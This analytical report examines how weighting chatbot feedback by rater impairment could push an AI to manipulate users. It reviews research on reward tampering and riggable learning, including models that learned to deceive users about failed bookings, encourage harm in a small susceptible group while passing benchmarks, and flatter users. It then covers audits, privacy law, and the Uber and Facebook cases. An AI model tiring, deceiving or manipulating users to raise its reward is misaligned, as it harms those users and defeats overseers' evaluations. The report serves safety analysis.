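An AI trained on weighted feedback can therefore score better by improving its answers, by putting users in a state where they approve more readily, or by changing who looks impaired. In reinforcement learning, the AI tries varied behaviour, and whatever scores well becomes more common. If the chatbot asks irritated users more follow-up questions in some conversations, and their complaints then count for less, training will favour the extra questions. This can happen without the chatbot planning it or knowing that a detector exists.

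The gain depends on the chatbot drawing out its exchanges with critics more than those with supporters. If it also drew out its exchanges with supporters until half of them were flagged, the weighted totals would be 36 and 24, and approval would still be 60%. But a chatbot can often recognise a critic from a complaint earlier in the conversation. It may also spend longer with dissatisfied people for the good reason that their problems are not yet solved, so critics' feedback could count for less even before any training encourages this.

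### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study an agent that acts while still learning what to maximise. Its learning process is a rule that turns its history of actions and observations into probabilities for different reward functions. The process is riggable if the agent's choice of actions can change the average reward function it expects to end up with. It is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the world, which the agent's actions can reveal but not alter.

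Their example is a child who will become either a banker or a doctor and settles the question by asking one parent. Banking brings a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can determine the career by choosing which parent to ask. If the parents always agree but the child doesn't know on which career, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either parent only reveals the answer.

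A flag based on typing during the conversation makes the company's learning riggable, because the chatbot's behavior changes the approval rate the company can expect to measure. That rate is 60% if the chatbot keeps its exchanges short and 71% if it prolongs those with critics. A flag based on a vigilance test taken before the conversation would be uninfluenceable within that conversation, since nothing the chatbot says could change the result. Over a longer period, the chatbot could still influence the result, for example by keeping the person up late the night before the test.

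An agent with a riggable process may accept a guaranteed loss to get the reward function it can satisfy most easily. If asking the mother loses the child 1 point under either career, the child still asks her, because 9 is more than 1. Such an agent may also avoid learning. In one simulation by Armstrong and colleagues, both parents would have said "doctor", so the agent asked neither, stayed undecided and collected the banker's money. It scored 4.9 by its own half-and-half standard but −0.1 by the standard its parents would have given it. A chatbot that asks for ratings only when a conversation has gone well gains in the same way.

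Keeping the average the same does not stop an agent from manipulating its reward. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent is rewarded for a win by white or by black, and the agent then plays that side. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward without changing which side it will play. Each reward function still has a 50% chance, so the process is not riggable, but the agent is now rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

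### Tiring the user and fooling the detector

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses causal diagrams to study agents' incentives. An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if a causal chain runs from its actions, through that thing, to its reward. With impairment weighting, one such chain runs from the chatbot's reply to the user's typing, then to the flag, the weight and the reward. The diagram shows that an incentive is possible, but whether one exists depends on how strong each link is.

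Two kinds of tampering are relevant here. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) defines feedback tampering as influencing the users who train a learned reward model. Keeping a critic talking until she is exhausted would be an example. Input tampering leaves the reward function alone but gives it false information, as when a self-driving car exploits a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived. Getting a rested critic to copy out an awkward string of symbols, so that her typing looks uneven, would be closer to input tampering. A better detector would help against the second tactic but not the first, because the exhausted critic really is impaired and the detector is right to flag her.

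*REALab* (2020) argues that any feedback mechanism can be influenced, and gives the example of a personal assistant that gets its user hooked on games because this makes the user's preferences easier to predict and satisfy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse such cases by letting a person's evaluations depend on a mental state that the AI can change. In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates this at −100 the first time, but it turns him into a believer who rates it at +100 each time after that. An AI that maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at the time will convert him whenever it has at least three steps.

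Discounting impaired feedback is meant to avoid this by trusting only one of the person's states. Carroll and colleagues call the general version "privileged reward" and find two problems with it. Someone has to decide which state to trust, and an AI that serves that state may still push the person out of it. Their example is Derek, who wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI judged by his present ambition would make him a poet and keep him miserable. Similarly, a rested person might ask a chatbot to make sure she finishes a report by Friday, whatever it takes. If the chatbot keeps her at her desk for three nights, her complaints will count for little because she is exhausted.

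They compare eight objectives, including judging the AI by the person's initial preferences, by their final ones, or by those they would have had without the AI. Each objective either permits undesirable influence in some example or is so cautious that the AI may have to do nothing. The examples are small and invented, so they show that these failures can happen but not how common they would be.

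### Training on simulated users

The approval example requires a chatbot to learn to treat one group of users differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that this can happen, at least with simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to be safe, and had other language models play the users and supply the ratings. After each round, they trained the model on its best- and worst-rated conversations. They used about 128,000 opening situations, which covered therapy-like conversations, booking a trip, advice on a risky decision and political questions.

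When all the simulated users gave ratings that could reward harmful behaviour, the model learned such behaviour within a few rounds. It encouraged people who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, and it told users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed.

The researchers then divided the therapy users into two groups. Users in the first group had background descriptions implying that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded it for encouraging their harmful wishes. Users in the second group seemed independent and did not reward this. Even when only 2% of users were in the first group, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while responding appropriately to almost everyone else. It could do this because behaving well towards the other 98% did not reduce its reward. The result also held when the descriptions did not say that the susceptible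 users were gullible.

With 2% of users susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original on standard benchmarks for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity, so these benchmarks would have missed the problem.

The model is small and now old, but Williams and colleagues also found harmful behaviour after training Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The bigger limitation is that the researchers designed the simulated users to reward manipulation. The experiment shows what training does if such users exist and leave recognisable clues, but not how many real users would reward manipulation. The conversations were also only one or two exchanges long. Training on conversations of up to ten steps was unstable and did not produce significantly more harm, so the experiment provides little evidence about a chatbot that wears someone down over an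 evening.

### Training on real users' reactions

The flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 is a milder case involving real users. OpenAI says the small number of users who tried the update before launch seemed to like it, and most other evaluations looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no launch test measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

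The trial with users was a weak safeguard because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used in training. If those ratings favoured flattery, a flattering model would score well in both training and the trial. A company that used impairment-weighted approval both to train a model and to test it would have the same problem, because it would see only the 71%.

OpenAI introduced several changes together, so the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from user ratings. OpenAI also saw cases where the chatbot's memory of a user made sycophancy worse. Models can also be sycophantic without such ratings. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 families of open models through training and found that most already gave in to users before post-training, the stage that includes learning from human preferences. But post-training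 largely determined which questions a released model gave in on.

A later experiment at Meta isolates the effect of user feedback much better. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would react to an answer with a heart emoji (a Love reaction). They trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight this prediction had, and randomly assigned real users to them.

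| Weight on predicted Love reactions | Change in Love reactions |
|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) |
| 0.1 | +9.7% |
| 0.3 | +28% |

All three versions also had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, but scores for both fell in the two versions trained on Love reactions. The most visible change was a more positive and bubbly tone. When training put too much emphasis on the reactions, the chatbot repeatedly ended messages with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!".

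Users gave Love reactions to only about 0.1% of messages, often to end a conversation warmly. A 28% rise is about three more reactions per 10,000 messages. The closing line may have prompted people to react when they would otherwise have left. If so, it influenced whose feedback the company receives in a way that looks harmless.

None of these experiments weighted feedback by the rater's impairment. There seems to be no published case of an AI learning to tire users who rate it poorly, or to make them look tired, because a detector would then discount their ratings. The experiments show that training on user ratings can produce behaviour that raises ratings without helping people, and that a model can learn to limit such behaviour to a small group of users. They don't show that a chatbot could change people's typing enough to trigger a detector, or that the resulting gain in reward would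 be large enough for training to reinforce the behaviour.

Researchers could test this fairly cheaply with simulated users whose typing slows as a conversation goes on. They would train one chatbot with a weight of 0.2 on flagged ratings and another with full weight on every rating. If only the first learned to prolong its exchanges with critics, the weighting would be the likely cause. That result would show that the incentive can work in principle, but the size of the effect would depend on how the researchers programmed the simulated typing to slow.

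### Fixing the flag before the AI acts

A company could set the flag using only what happens before the chatbot's first reply. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the principle with a reward function in an envelope. If an agent must maximise the function that someone put there an hour ago, it can't change that function. If it must maximise whatever function the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own. It also can't change the function if it must maximise the one the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody turned the agent on.

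The first version is easy to apply to a flag but leaves the detector with very little data. The typing detector that Acien and colleagues tested made many mistakes even with 150 keystrokes, and many opening messages are shorter than that. An early flag also misses someone who starts drinking after the first message. The third version could use the whole conversation, but the company would have to estimate how the person would have typed if the chatbot had behaved differently.

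Setting the rules in advance also makes them harder to correct. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. If engineers retrain the detector every month on recent conversations, the chatbot's past behaviour will affect what the detector treats as normal. Freezing the detector prevents this but also preserves its mistakes, such as flagging everyone who buys a new type of keyboard.

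### Keeping the detector out of training

As long as the detector's flag affects the reward, training can favour behaviour that triggers the flag, even if the chatbot never receives it. Everitt and colleagues likewise doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process would keep working as agents become more capable.

The company could go further and use the detector only to study its data, giving every rating full weight in training. The AI would then gain nothing from triggering the flag, but the company would no longer be discounting flagged ratings.

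Another option is to have paid annotators rate finished conversations. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it, so it can't tailor its behaviour to that person's weaknesses. The model also can't keep a particular annotator up late. But an annotator may not know whether an answer solved the user's problem, and the model can still learn tricks that work on annotators in general.

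Filtering out suspicious conversations before training does not reliably prevent harm. Williams and colleagues used another language model to remove conversations in which the chatbot behaved harmfully. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of travelling instead. Mixing in ordinary safety data did not help much in the therapy setting, even at up to 75% of the training data. Training with a filter for needlessly long conversations might similarly lead a chatbot to tire people in ways the filter doesn't detect.

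### Ignoring effects through the user's state

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose rewarding an agent only for effects that do not pass through "delicate" parts of the world, meaning parts the agent should not use as a means to an end. To calculate the reward, the designer replaces the actual delicate state with an estimate of what it would have been if the agent had taken a default action.

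In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short path is worth 10 points and the long path 1, but a person is blocking the short one. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. If the person's position is treated as delicate, the agent's reward is calculated as if the person were still on the path, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent will use the short path, because it ignores only its own opportunities to move the person.

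When weighting feedback by impairment, the company would give each person the weight they would have had after a standard conversation. In the approval example, the critics would keep their full weight however long the chatbot kept them talking, and measured approval would stay at 60%. The chatbot would still benefit from giving better answers.

The difficulty is estimating what would have happened. Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond a single step, experiments alone generally can't determine these effects, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions. A company could randomly give some users a standard chatbot and record how often the detector flags people like them at each hour. That would give a group average, but the flag was meant to show whether a particular person was drunk, and the average would not show whether that person would have been drunk tonight anyway.

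Their method also protects only what the designer lists as delicate. They tested it in a simulated recommendation service with ten types of user, where people became more interested in whatever topics they saw and returned more often after good recommendations. Treating preferences as delicate slowed the drift in users' tastes without much loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The researchers left loyalty unprotected because they considered it fair to earn loyalty through good service, and the method had no noticeable effect on how loyalty changed. But loyalty determined which users visited most often, and so whose clicks the system learned from. A company concerned about whose feedback counts would have to decide whether to protect loyalty too.

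### Auditing who gets discounted

The easiest check is to report approval with and without the weights. If an update raises weighted approval from 60% to 71% while unweighted approval stays at 60%, the gain came from the weights. The company can also compare flag rates for supporters and critics. A difference doesn't prove that the chatbot caused it, because tired people may be harder to please.

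Randomly assigning users to the old and new versions would help separate these explanations. Suppose the detector normally flags 10% of critics and the new version raises this to 15%. The company would need about 540 critics per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the new version affected only 2% of critics but raised their flag rate from 10% to 50%, the overall rate would rise to 10.8%, and the company would need about 18,000 per version. A large company has enough users for this, but a small one may not. The comparison could also mislead if the update changed which people became critics.

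An audit can find tampering only after it has begun, and someone then has to act on the finding. After overriding its testers' doubts about GPT-4o, OpenAI promised to let such concerns block a launch even when the trial results look good. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

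Judging a chatbot over a longer period could discourage it from tiring its critics, because people it exhausts may leave. But Carroll and colleagues show that a longer period can also make some kinds of influence worthwhile, as it did with Bob. If the critics leave and the company surveys only those who stay, measured long-term satisfaction will also rise.

### Counting impaired feedback in full

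Giving every rating full weight can still leave an incentive to impair users. If impaired people approve more readily, a chatbot trained on unweighted ratings can get better ratings by impairing them. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that language models should be optimised for people's well-being, describes reports of chatbots that kept affirming users' increasingly delusional beliefs instead of encouraging them to check the facts. It argues that such validation is a predictable result of training on short-term approval. These reports suggest that a person in a bad state may reward answers that make that state worse, though they don't show that any chatbot learned to make people unwell.

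The table compares two tactics, again starting from 60% approval. In the first, the chatbot impairs half of all users, which raises their approval by 20 percentage points. In the second, it impairs half of the critics, who still disapprove. The detector is assumed to be perfect.

| What the chatbot does | Full weight | Flagged ratings count 0.2 | Flagged ratings dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impairs nobody | 60% | 60% | 60% |
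| Impairs half of all users | 70% | 63% | 60% |
| Impairs half of the critics | 60% | 71% | 75% |

Discounting feedback makes the first tactic less rewarding and the second more rewarding. Which danger is greater depends partly on whether impairment makes people more approving, and the alcohol experiments gave conflicting results on even the direction of simpler changes. It also depends on how well a chatbot can identify its critics.

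Asking flagged people again the next day could reduce both incentives, because an impaired supporter might reconsider and an impaired critic could repeat the complaint. But the company would have to decide how to count people who don't reply. If half of the 20 flagged critics answered and the company dropped the rest, measured approval would still rise from 60% to 67% (60 of 90). If the company kept the original ratings of those who didn't reply, approval would stay at 60%, but a chatbot that impaired its supporters would still benefit whenever they ignored the message.

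## Privacy and exploitation: patents, company records and law

A company that weights people's feedback by how impaired they are has to collect data on how they type, pause and move. Those data can reveal much more than whether someone is drunk or tired, and other companies have already shown interest in knowing when people are vulnerable.

### What typing and phone data reveal

Typing rhythm helps to identify people. In 1975, researchers first suggested using it to check who is at a keyboard, according to *Keystroke Dynamics-Based Authentication Using Unique Keypad* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2021). The paper cites a 2002 phone study in which a system that checked users by how they typed a four-digit PIN had an equal error rate of 15%. This means that, at one threshold, the system rejected 15% of genuine users and accepted 15% of impostors.

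That is too inaccurate to identify one person among many. If a company compared an anonymous sample with 1,000 accounts, about 150 of the wrong accounts would match. But it is useful for checking a suspicion that two accounts belong to the same person. If the chance was 50% before the comparison, a match raises it to 85%.

Longer typing samples identify people better. Acien and colleagues built their fatigue detector on a network that recognises typists, so a company running it would compute numbers that identify each user before producing a fatigue score. The same keystroke timings can also reveal a person's approximate age and signs of Parkinson's disease.

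A personal baseline also records when someone is awake, works nights or goes on holiday. A month of activity before dawn might suggest that the person is observing Ramadan. Detectors often need this history to work well, so better detection tends to mean less privacy.

Repeated flags can reveal a habit even if each one is unreliable. Suppose a detector with 90% sensitivity and specificity checks one session every Friday for a year. Someone who is always sober would get about 5 flags, and someone who is drunk every other Friday would get about 26. The company could easily tell them apart. But if a person's arthritis often triggers the detector, the company could also mistake them for a regular drinker.

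### Uber's patents and its working system

In December 2016, Uber applied to patent a way of detecting passengers in an unusual state. The application, *Predicting user state using machine learning* (O'Herlihy, Merchant and colleagues, 2018), describes an app that would record typing errors, deleted characters, the angle of the phone and walking speed while someone ordered a ride. The app would compare these with the person's earlier requests and estimate the chance that they were acting out of character.

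Uber could then choose a driver with suitable experience, move the pickup to a well-lit place or alert the driver. If the probability of an unusual state was very high, it might not offer a driver at all. The application never defines that state. Axios' *Uber researches AI system to detect users in "unusual state"* (2018) named drunkenness as a good candidate, but one of the application's examples is a tired passenger who has trouble finding the car.

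The main claim of the patent by O'Herlihy, Merchant and colleagues (2020) includes comparison with the passenger's own average. If a passenger has too little history, the system can fill the gap with other people's data, which risks flagging anyone who is habitually slow. O'Herlihy, Merchant and colleagues (2023) obtained a second patent with the same title.

Drivers' feedback on past trips would help train the system. If drivers mistook a passenger's speech impediment for drunkenness, the system could learn to flag people who use their phones the way that passenger does.

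A patent does not show that a company built the invention. Uber did build a different system, Safety Risk Assessed Dispatch (S-RAD), which it uses to match riders with drivers. In *Uber's record on safety is clear*, Nilles (2025), Uber's head of safety for the Americas, gives an example: when a new rider requests a late-night trip in an area known for nightlife, Uber may give priority to drivers with a strong record of such trips. The example relies on time, place and the rider's history, not typing. Nilles credits S-RAD with a 10% reduction in the rate of reported sexual assault and misconduct.

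In 2023, S-RAD scored an intoxicated passenger's trip at 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, above the late-night average for the Phoenix area, according to trial evidence reported in Courthouse News' *In sexual assault trial, Uber driver admits lack of consent*. Uber did not tell her the score. An Uber director testified that telling riders would not be practical and that reading the score as a probability of assault would be misleading. A February 2026 verdict held Uber liable for her rape by the driver, as The Star's *Uber found liable in rape by driver* (2026) reports.

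S-RAD also gives a higher risk score to drivers who often seek night and weekend trips, because they may be looking for easy victims. Such a driver could use the driver alerts in Uber's patents to identify vulnerable passengers.

### Facebook and teenagers' emotions

In 2017, The Australian obtained a 23-page Facebook document about young people's emotions. According to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Created A Report That Described How Advertisers Could Target Insecure Teenagers*, the document described how Facebook could use posts and social contacts to work out when people as young as 14 felt "worthless" or "insecure", and how advertisers could reach them at those moments. The Conversation's *Protecting young people's privacy as Facebook claims it can identify their anxieties* reports that the analysis covered 6.4 million young people.

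Facebook's *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* called the story's premise misleading. The company said that it offered no tools for targeting people by emotional state, and that a researcher had used anonymous, aggregated data to help marketers understand how people express themselves. It denied that anyone had used the analysis to target ads, but admitted that the research had not gone through its usual review.

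Internal messages published in 2025 cast doubt on that denial. Grassley (2025), who chairs the US Senate Judiciary Committee, quoted them in a letter to Facebook's parent company, Meta. In an exchange about how to answer the story, Joel Kaplan, then a Facebook vice president, asked whether the company was unable to confirm that it didn't target people by insecurity or feelings. Rob Sherman, then deputy chief privacy officer, replied, "That's correct, unfortunately."

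Former Facebook executive Sarah Wynn-Williams told senators that the company systematically identified teenagers in a fragile state and sold advertisers access to them (*Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams*, 2025). In an example Senator Grassley attributes to her, a girl deletes a selfie and then sees ads for beauty products.

The messages suggest that senior staff could not rule out such targeting, but they don't show that any particular advertiser used it. Wynn-Williams also cites marketing advice on appealing to emotions and a patent application for inferring personality, which are evidence of interest in such targeting rather than of its use. The alleged targeting relied on posts, photos and other activity, so a company may not need typing rhythm to detect when someone is vulnerable.

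| System | Proposed | Built | Used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's detector of unusual states | Yes, in its patents | No public evidence | No public evidence |
| Uber's S-RAD | Yes | Yes | Yes, to match riders and drivers |
| Facebook's analysis of teenagers' emotions | Yes, according to reports of the leaked document | Facebook admits doing the analysis | Facebook denies using it for ads; Wynn-Williams alleges emotional targeting was widespread |

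### Is an inferred state health data?

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, forbids companies to process data about a person's health unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. A diagnosis clearly counts as health data. A guess based on typing is less obvious, but the EU's Court of Justice has read Article 9 broadly:

- In 2022, it held that Article 9 covers data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly. The case concerned a partner's name, which could disclose someone's sexual orientation.
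- In a 2023 case about Meta, it held that the ban applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company wanted it.
- In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that online orders for pharmacy medicines are health data even if the customer might be buying for someone else.

After these rulings, a company could hardly argue that a probable sign of dementia isn't health data just because the detector might be wrong. It is less clear whether a single flag for drunkenness is health data, since one evening's drinking may reveal little about a person's health. Flags every Friday for a year could suggest alcohol dependence, and it would be much harder to argue that those aren't health data.

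A broad reading of Article 9 of the GDPR could go too far. Ordinary typing logs may contain signs of arthritis, so almost any website with a text box might hold health data. A court might limit Article 9 to avoid that result, but the limit probably wouldn't protect a company that deliberately infers impairment and treats people differently because of it.

Washington State's My Health My Data Act covers information about a person's physical or mental health status, explicitly including what a company derives from non-health data by machine learning. A company needs consent to collect such information unless it needs the information to provide something the person requested. A chatbot can answer a question without knowing whether the user is drunk, so a company would probably need consent to use a detector to decide how much weight to give a user's ratings. As with the GDPR, however, one evening's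 drunkenness might not count as a health status.

### Is typing rhythm biometric data?

Under the GDPR, data count as biometric only if they allow or confirm someone's unique identification, and Article 9 protects them only when a company uses them to identify someone uniquely. A company that uses typing rhythm only to detect fatigue could therefore fall outside Article 9's rule on biometric data but still be subject to its rule on health data.

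The EU's AI Act defines biometric data without the GDPR's requirement that the data can identify a person. The European Commission's guidelines on banned AI practices treat keystroke patterns as biometric data, according to the law firm Freshfields. However, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that another part of the Act calls for interpreting the term in light of the GDPR. If courts did so, the Act's rules on biometric systems might not cover a detector that couldn't identify anyone.

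Washington's Act expressly includes typing and walking patterns that contain identifying information. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which has led to many lawsuits over fingerprints and face scans, covers only fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the retina, iris, hand or face, not typing rhythm.

### Does the AI Act treat fatigue as an emotion?

The AI Act defines emotion recognition as using biometric data to identify or infer emotions or intentions. Recital 18, an explanatory passage in the Act, excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, and gives the example of systems that detect tiredness in pilots and drivers. It does not mention drunkenness, which is probably also a physical state. Distress is much closer to the emotions the recital lists, such as sadness and anger.

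The difference matters most for paid annotators, because Article 5 bans AI systems that infer emotions at work from biometric data. A company in the EU could look for fatigue in its annotators' typing without breaking this ban, but not for distress, the state that most concerned Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk. The ban has exceptions for medical and safety purposes, but the Commission's guidelines do not extend them to general monitoring of stress or burnout. According to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*, the ban also does not cover emotions inferred from written text. The company could therefore analyse what annotators write, which may reveal more about their feelings than their typing rhythm does.

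The boundary between fatigue and emotion is hard to apply because depression, like fatigue, can slow typing. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that people can mistake signs of fatigue for emotions. A company could call its product a fatigue detector even if many of the people it flagged were sad.

Emotion recognition is legal outside work and education but counts as high-risk, which brings extra duties. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* summarises further Commission guidance that also classes sorting people by health data as high-risk, but leaves out purely physical states such as fatigue. A dementia detector might therefore face stricter rules than a fatigue detector.

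Companies must also tell people when they use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, which means using biometric data to assign people to categories. The European Commission (2026) explains in its transparency guidelines that this duty applies even if the company analyses the data later. It is unclear whether "impaired tonight" is a category in this sense. If it is, the company would have to disclose that it uses such a system, but the AI Act would not require it to explain why.

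### Is exploiting an impaired person banned?

Article 5 also bans AI systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, as EPR explains. The ban applies only if the system distorts a person's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Dementia could qualify as a disability. Being drunk or short of sleep is not on the list, so a chatbot that sold expensive subscriptions to tired people at 2 a.m. would not break this rule merely because of the timing.

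A separate ban on harmful manipulation protects everyone. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, it can apply even if nobody intended the system to manipulate people. It could therefore cover a chatbot that learned manipulative behaviour from training on user feedback. But the ban requires significant harm, which would be hard to prove if the only effect was that a critic's rating counted for less.

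Both bans have applied since February 2025. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that the Commission's guidelines on them are not binding. Courts may therefore interpret the bans differently.

The 2026 amendments to the EU AI Act did not close the gap for temporary impairment. They added two bans, concerning sexual imagery made without consent and child sexual abuse material, that apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). They also postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as emotion recognition by 16 months, to December 2027, but rolled back nothing already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Proposed changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

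### Can someone consent while impaired?

If an inferred state is health data, the company will usually need explicit consent, and the person may be impaired when asked for it. In England, the Court of Appeal considered impaired consent in *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026). A problem gambler, known as RTM, had sued Sky Betting and Gaming for placing cookies on his devices, processing his data and sending him marketing. The High Court had held that his consent was invalid, partly because his gambling problem had impaired his autonomy.

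The Court of Appeal overturned that decision. It held that a company must prove that the person did something that signified agreement, and that the agreement was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. These tests are all objective, so the company does not have to prove what the person was thinking, and the person's impaired ability to make decisions is irrelevant. The court also rejected an argument that the company's knowledge of the gambling problem should matter.

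By the same reasoning, a drunk user's click on "I agree" might well be valid in the UK even if the company's own detector had just flagged the user. But the case concerned addiction, not drunkenness, and EU courts do not have to follow it. Lewis Silkin's *Consent is objective not subjective* (2026) adds that side remarks in the judgment may have made a different legal argument possible.

A company that relied on such a click would be inconsistent, because it would be treating the user's judgment as too poor to rate a chatbot's answer but good enough to agree to the use of health data.

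The company can't solve this by checking for impairment before it asks for consent, because the check is the processing that needs consent. It could ask during the day, when fewer people are likely to be drunk, and ask again a few days later. Under the GDPR, people can also withdraw consent at any time, so the company couldn't ignore a withdrawal just because the user seemed drunk.

Waiting is much less useful for someone with dementia, who may never be better able to decide than they are now. Paid annotators may not feel free to refuse an employer even when they are sober and rested.

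### What safeguards leave exposed

Processing the data on the user's phone keeps the raw timings from the company. But if the phone then sends the company a rating with a weight of 0.2 attached, the company learns that the detector flagged the user.

The phone could hide this by reporting the opposite of the detector's result some of the time, say 25%. The company could still estimate how many users the detector flags, because the errors are predictable across a large group. But at a 2% base rate and 90% sensitivity and specificity, the share of flags that are correct would fall from 15.5% to 4.5%. The company could use these reports to study feedback in general, but they would be almost useless for weighing one person's rating.

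Discarding the text protects what people wrote but leaves most of the other information, including the typing rhythm that identifies people. Timings may also contain clues to the text, since Althoff and colleagues had to allow for differences between keys.

Deleting data soon after collection makes it harder to reconstruct someone's routine, but calculating a personal baseline requires past data. A company could keep only each person's average speed and its usual variation, and delete the timestamps. Those two numbers could still hint at age or illness. If a flag reduced a rating's influence on a model, deleting the flag after the model has been trained doesn't restore that influence.

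Telling people that their feedback counted for less would let them object. But when impairment is rare, most of these messages would go to people who were not impaired. The message could also reveal the suspected impairment to a partner or parent who sees the phone. A neutral message could ask users to confirm the rating without mentioning impairment, but they might not realise that the company was inferring anything about their health.
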